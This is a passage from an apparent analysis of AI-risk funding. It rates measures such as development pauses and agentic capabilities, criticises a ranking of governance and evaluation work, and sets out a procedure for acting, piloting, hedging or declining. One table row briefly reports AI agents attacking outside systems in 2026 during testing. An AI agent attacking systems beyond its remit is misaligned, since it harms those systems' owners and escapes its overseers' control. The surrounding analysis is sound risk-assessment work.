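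| A pause in AI development | Somewhat riskier, because malicious actors could get ahead | Companies paused some work for weeks in 2026, which is too short to show whether rivals would overtake them |
| Designing and deploying new agentic capabilities (the ability to act independently) | Risky, though the expected value could be high | AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026 |

The low rating for agentic capabilities has held up best. The high rating for governance and evaluations now looks too generous for some of the work in that category. An evaluation that gives a capable model an internet connection and removes its safeguards is much more likely to backfire than one that asks it written questions. The high rating also fits poorly with Clatterbuck's point elsewhere in the talk that actions are harder to predict when they set off reactions among people, such as a law against nuclear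 war that might make war more likely. AI governance sets off reactions among companies and states, so by that standard it should not be rated as highly as air filters.

However, the evidence does not show that the ranking is wrong. The testing incidents did little damage, as far as is known, and led to better controls, and nobody has tried a long pause. The categories are probably too broad to rank. A sealed evaluation, a reporting rule and a licensing system can cause harm in different ways, and an analyst will learn more by examining those ways than by categorizing the measures.

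### Deciding between acting, hedging, piloting and declining

For a particular measure, a funder can work through the options in this order:

1. **Act** if the expected net benefit is positive across the whole plausible range of π, allowing for rare, severe harms, and if waiting to learn more would cost more than the information is worth.
2. **Pilot** if a study or a small trial could change the decision in time. This applies to measures that look slightly harmful as well as to those that look good. The information must be worth more than the study and the delay cost, and the trial must not risk harm that nobody can reverse. Write the stopping rule before starting.
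3. **Hedge** if no one can learn the direction in time but another measure does well in the circumstances where this one fails. Work out the combined effect in each of those circumstances, including any interference between the two measures, and check how large an unknown common failure would have to be to make the total negative.
4. **Decline** if none of these is available, and spend the money on a measure with a clearer direction. Record which finding would reopen the question, such as evidence that no rival is close behind.
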